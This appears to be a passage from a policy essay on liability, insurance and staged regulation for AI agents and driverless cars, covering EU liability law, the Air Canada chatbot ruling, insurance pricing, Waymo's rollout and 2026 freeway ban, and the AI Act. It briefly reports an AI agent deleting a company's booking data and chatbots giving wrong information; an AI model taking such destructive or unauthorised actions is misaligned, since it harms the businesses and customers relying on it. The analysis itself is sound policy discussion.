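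The directive doesn't cover much of the damage that AI agents do. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. PocketOS, as a company, could not have used it to recover the cost of its deleted bookings. Someone wrongly refused a benefit could not use it to claim the money, though they might have a claim for a medically recognised psychological injury. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state removes that defence.

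If the manufacturer is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. That helps the victims, but it doesn't give a company with few assets any more reason to take care.

A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have made it easier to sue for harm caused by negligent use or supply of AI. The European Commission introduced it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it because no agreement was in sight, and it did so that October. Such claims still depend on each country's own law.

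### What courts have decided

In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 including fees. A large company's legal bill for such a case can far exceed the award. But few customers will sue over a few hundred dollars, so a company may pay almost nothing for an error that costs each of 10,000 people a small amount.

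Two American rulings have let claims proceed against companies that supply AI, though neither found anyone liable. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that Workday, whose software screens applications, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it and could be liable for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product with a defective design.

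None of these cases involved an agent that deleted a company's data or spent its money. Contracts between businesses often limit the supplier's liability, so a small customer may bear most of a loss that only the supplier could have prevented.

### How insurance can price reliability

An insurer that covers an AI system's mistakes has to estimate the expected loss and charge at least that much. If it offers a lower premium to companies that test their agents, keep separate backups or delay deletions, companies have an immediate reason to take these precautions, even if they would never have ended up in court.

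Compulsory insurance could also solve the judgment-proof problem, but only if the insurer can see how careful the company is (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). The table applies Shavell's reasoning to the start-up that could halve its risk by spending $200,000 a year on tests.

| Situation | What testing saves the start-up per year | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|
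| It has enough money to pay the whole loss | $500,000 | Yes |
| It has $10 million and no insurance | $50,000 | No |
| It must insure the whole loss, and the insurer can verify the tests | $500,000 in premiums | Yes |
| It must insure the whole loss, and the insurer cannot verify the tests | Nothing | No |

In the last case, insurance weakens the start-up's incentive further, because the firm no longer risks its own $10 million. Shavell adds that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets, including some whose products would do more good than harm.

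Insurers also need records of past losses. An insurer needs roughly 100 claims from a known amount of use to estimate the claim rate to within about 20%. Incident collections don't record the amount of use, and claims involving older models may be a poor guide to how often a new model will lead to claims.

Shared faults are even harder to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, they average $10 million in total and rarely exceed $20 million. If all 1,000 customers use the same model and any fault would affect them all at once, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

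With good claims data, an insurer could charge less to cover driverless taxis than human drivers, and raise the price if a software update made the taxis worse. In a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, driverless cars from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no injury claims. A later study covering 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims, according to Waymo, which collaborated on the research.

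Insurers have been more cautious about other uses of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI in several kinds of liability policy. Other companies sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before insuring it. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and a newer company, AIUC, combines insurance for agents with a safety standard and audits. These schemes meet Shavell's condition better than an ordinary policy because the insurer examines the system before pricing it.

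An exclusion can also slow delegation, because a wealthy company that loses its cover has to bear the risk itself. A company with few assets may carry on as before, and then nobody can pay its victims. The dedicated policies are too new to show whether premiums make companies more careful about what they delegate.

### Waymo's staged rollout

California requires driverless taxi companies to get permission in stages. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, the Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the cars before they can use public roads, and the commission must give separate approval before they can carry the public.

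| Date | What California allowed Waymo to do |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Test cars with nobody in the driver's seat |
| February 2022 | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | Give free rides without a driver |
| August 2023 | Charge for driverless rides in San Francisco |
| March 2024 | Expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula |
| May 2025 | Expand to more of the Peninsula and San José |
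| August 2026 | Expand further across the state and use a new vehicle |

Staged rollout, like the ETOPS programme for twin-engine aircraft, needs evidence from each stage and a regulator able to reverse a step. A draft of revised rules from the California DMV (2025) asked applicants to report the previous year's braking events, times the automation was switched off, and times a car got stuck.

Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles through June 2026, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Others can repeat Waymo's own analysis because it uses public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. Waymo raised the human figure to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than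 people* (2026) gives an independent estimate of 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths.

At Waymo's injury-crash rates, total injury crashes would rise only if robotaxis drove more than 5.6 miles for every mile that people stopped driving, so delegation has probably reduced total losses here. Waiting for a perfect system would also have done harm, since the company's figures imply that its robotaxis avoided 841 injury crashes.

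### The freeway ban

The 82% figure doesn't cover freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and its *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles with employees and guests as evidence that it was ready. That many miles can still include few examples of a rare hazard. If a car met a construction closure once every 10,000 freeway miles, three million miles would include about 300 closures. Handling all of them correctly would show only that the cars fail at fewer than 1% of closures.

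On 18 May 2026 Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed restrictions, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to correct the problem. On 5 November three cars entered another closure, on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

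The brake worked in some respects. The DMV acted within six days and restricted only freeway driving, so the city service, which had much stronger evidence behind it, could continue. Waymo went further than the order and paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its rival Cruise was banned in 2023 only after one of its cars had run over and pinned a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first (Fortune, 2024, *Waymo approved to expand robotaxi service in California*). Regulators had let Cruise charge for driverless rides across San Francisco less than three months earlier.

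The ban came late for construction workers, though, because the same kind of failure had already happened in May. The company's correction before the cars returned to freeways did not prevent another, and it was partly luck that nobody was hurt. A better test before their return would have counted how many closures the cars handled correctly, including confusing ones, instead of relying on total miles. The ban may also have a drawback, because some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Nobody has published a comparison of freeway crash rates that would show whether this raises or lowers injuries.

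IIHS warns that the national reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to read and classify crash descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Software agents without a gate

A company needs no permit to connect an AI agent to its customer database, so if agents start making a new kind of error, no public body can respond by restricting permits. OpenAI widened access to its Dots agents in stages, but no regulator had to review the results of the first stage before the second began.

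The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a gate, because it will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test accuracy and design for human oversight before the systems are sold. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare benefits, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

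Even then, providers will assess most of the listed systems themselves. The list is based on fields such as employment and policing, so a general-purpose coding agent will usually fall outside the high-risk rules, regardless of how much data it has permission to change or delete. The rules might not have covered Robodebt's averaging either, because the Act doesn't treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI.

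Companies that host data could grant permissions to AI agents in stages without waiting for a law. Railway, for example, could let each new agent only read data at first, then make reversible changes, and permanently delete data only after it has handled enough test cases correctly. Railway could also withdraw one permission after a failure and keep the others, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving.
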